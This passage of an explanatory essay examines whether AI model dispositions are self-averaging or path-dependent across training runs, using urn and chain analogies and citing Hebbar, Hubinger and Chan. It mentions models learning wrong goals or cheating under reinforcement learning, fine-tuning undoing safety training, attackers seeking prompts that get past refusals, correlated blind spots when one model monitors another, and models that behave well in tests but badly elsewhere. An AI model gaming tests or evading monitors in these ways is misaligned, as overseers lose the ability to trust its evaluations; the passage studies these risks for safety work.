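| Weight decay, other features favor the cue | Yes | Not always |
| Gibbs learner with log-odds near zero and low barriers | No | No |

In the third case, many runs would follow the proxy at the start, but hardly any would do so after the random part had decayed, so a developer who checked early would raise many false alarms.

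In response, one reader noted that induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, form at about the same point in training across many model sizes and architectures. Another suggested that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviors, which fits most of the repeated runs published since. Direct evidence about goals comes from researchers who trained more than 1,000 small agents in simple mazes. They found that changing only the random seed could change which wrong goal an agent learned, and that some goals appeared in only about one in 500 runs.

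Another reader expected most safety-relevant path dependence to come from models that influence their own training data, as they do in reinforcement learning. An urn with colored balls shows why this feedback can prevent averaging. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same color. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but the value it settles at is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first few draws affect that value most. If the colors stand for honest work and cheating, and a rewarded attempt makes the next attempt of that kind more likely, the normalized variance V between runs is 1/3 however long training lasts.

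Starting with more balls reduces this variation. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color, the final share has a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, and V is about 0.01. A pretrained model with strong tendencies is like an urn that starts with many balls. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should make runs diverge most on behaviors for which pretraining left no strong tendency.

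### Random starts and chosen changes

One reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's essay bet that current architectures have almost no path dependence, since different groups replicate each other's results so easily. Another disagreed, citing a network 500 neurons wide trained on toy data with two classes. Applying a penalty during the first 100 steps to push weights toward zero led to a different boundary between the classes than training without it, and that boundary remained for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed.

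The second reader argued that a simple intervention can change the result of training even when nearly all random starts lead to the same one. If only one run in 10^15 ends differently, picking it out takes about 50 bits of selection, because 2^50 is about 10^15, and a deliberate change to training can easily supply that much. The first reader agreed but preferred not to call this path dependence.

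Random changes to the contributions largely cancel in an average, but changes chosen to push in the same direction add up. In the earlier example, a run follows branch A if the average of its contributions, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 1, is positive. With a million contributions, practically every run takes branch A. Adding or subtracting 0.02 at random from each contribution moves the average by only about 0.00002, so practically every run still takes branch A. Subtracting 0.02 from every contribution, a change of the same size, moves the average to −0.01, and practically every run takes branch B.

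A disposition that is self-averaging across seeds may therefore still change when someone deliberately edits the training data. For example, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which further fine-tuning easily undid safety training. Repeating the original safety training with a hundred seeds could show perfectly consistent refusals without revealing this weakness.

### What a theory of averages leaves out

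Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, doubts that learning mechanics will become a theory of deep learning as a whole. Chan grants that there will be some theory, but says that so far it has mostly explained facts that were already known. The main practical exception is a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and starting weights as models grow, but toy models can yield those too. Above all, learning mechanics doesn't aim to identify which algorithms a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one.

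If a quantity is self-averaging, the average already describes it, so knowing the particular network would add little. Chan's objection is therefore strongest for properties that vary between networks. A commenter on the review made this distinction using materials, where gas-like behavior is generic but fatigue and fracture strength can depend sensitively on the sample.

A chain shows the difference. If the strength of its links and their stretch under a load both vary by 23%, the total stretch of a 10,000-link chain varies by only 0.23%, because it is a sum. But the chain breaks at its weakest link, and under a standard model of material strength (a Weibull distribution with shape 5), its breaking load varies by 23% however many links it has. Longer chains are also weaker, and one with 10,000 links is about a sixth as strong as a single link.

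Refusals can be measured by their average rate over thousands of prompts or by the single prompt that best gets around them. An attacker looks for that prompt, which can differ from run to run even when the average rate doesn't.

The commenter also took the limited success of current theory as a sign that researchers need a better theory of data. Chan replied that networks' ability to fit random labels had already made this clear in 2016, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful. The data clearly matter for dispositions, but a theory of data alone could not explain why two training runs on the same data produce models that refuse different prompts.

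### Consequences for safety work

If dispositions are stable across training runs, safety research takes much less work. Researchers can learn about later runs of a recipe by experimenting on one run, and a test result remains valid when a developer retrains the model. Applying that result to larger models still requires knowing how the average changes with size. Different laboratories could also expect similar results from similar recipes, while strong path dependence might require them to copy one another's procedures exactly, as Hebbar and Hubinger point out.

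The drawback of goals that behave like averages is that every training run shares the same faults. Suppose a developer uses one model to check another, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, both models miss 1% of dangerous actions. If the models come from the same recipe and miss exactly the same actions, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. If their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Retraining the checking model with a new seed helps only to the extent that dispositions vary between seeds.

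If a model's dispositions vary between training runs, developers have to test every run, even when they retrain with the same data and settings. They can also train several models and keep the best one. If misbehavior rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the best of ten runs will have a rate of about 12% on average. This selection works only for behavior that the tests can detect. Developers could select a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, and choosing among more runs would make it more likely that the candidates include such a model.

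The timing of tests also matters for unstable dispositions. If early differences between runs persist, developers can examine a model halfway through training, while it is still relatively simple, and stop or correct a bad run. Hebbar and Hubinger consider this the main advantage of path dependence. If late training erases early structures, only a test of the finished model is informative.

If pretraining runs fail at a similar rate but on different prompts, a list of one run's failures is a poor guide to the next run's. Developers would then have to search for weak points again after each run and rebuild any filter based on the results.
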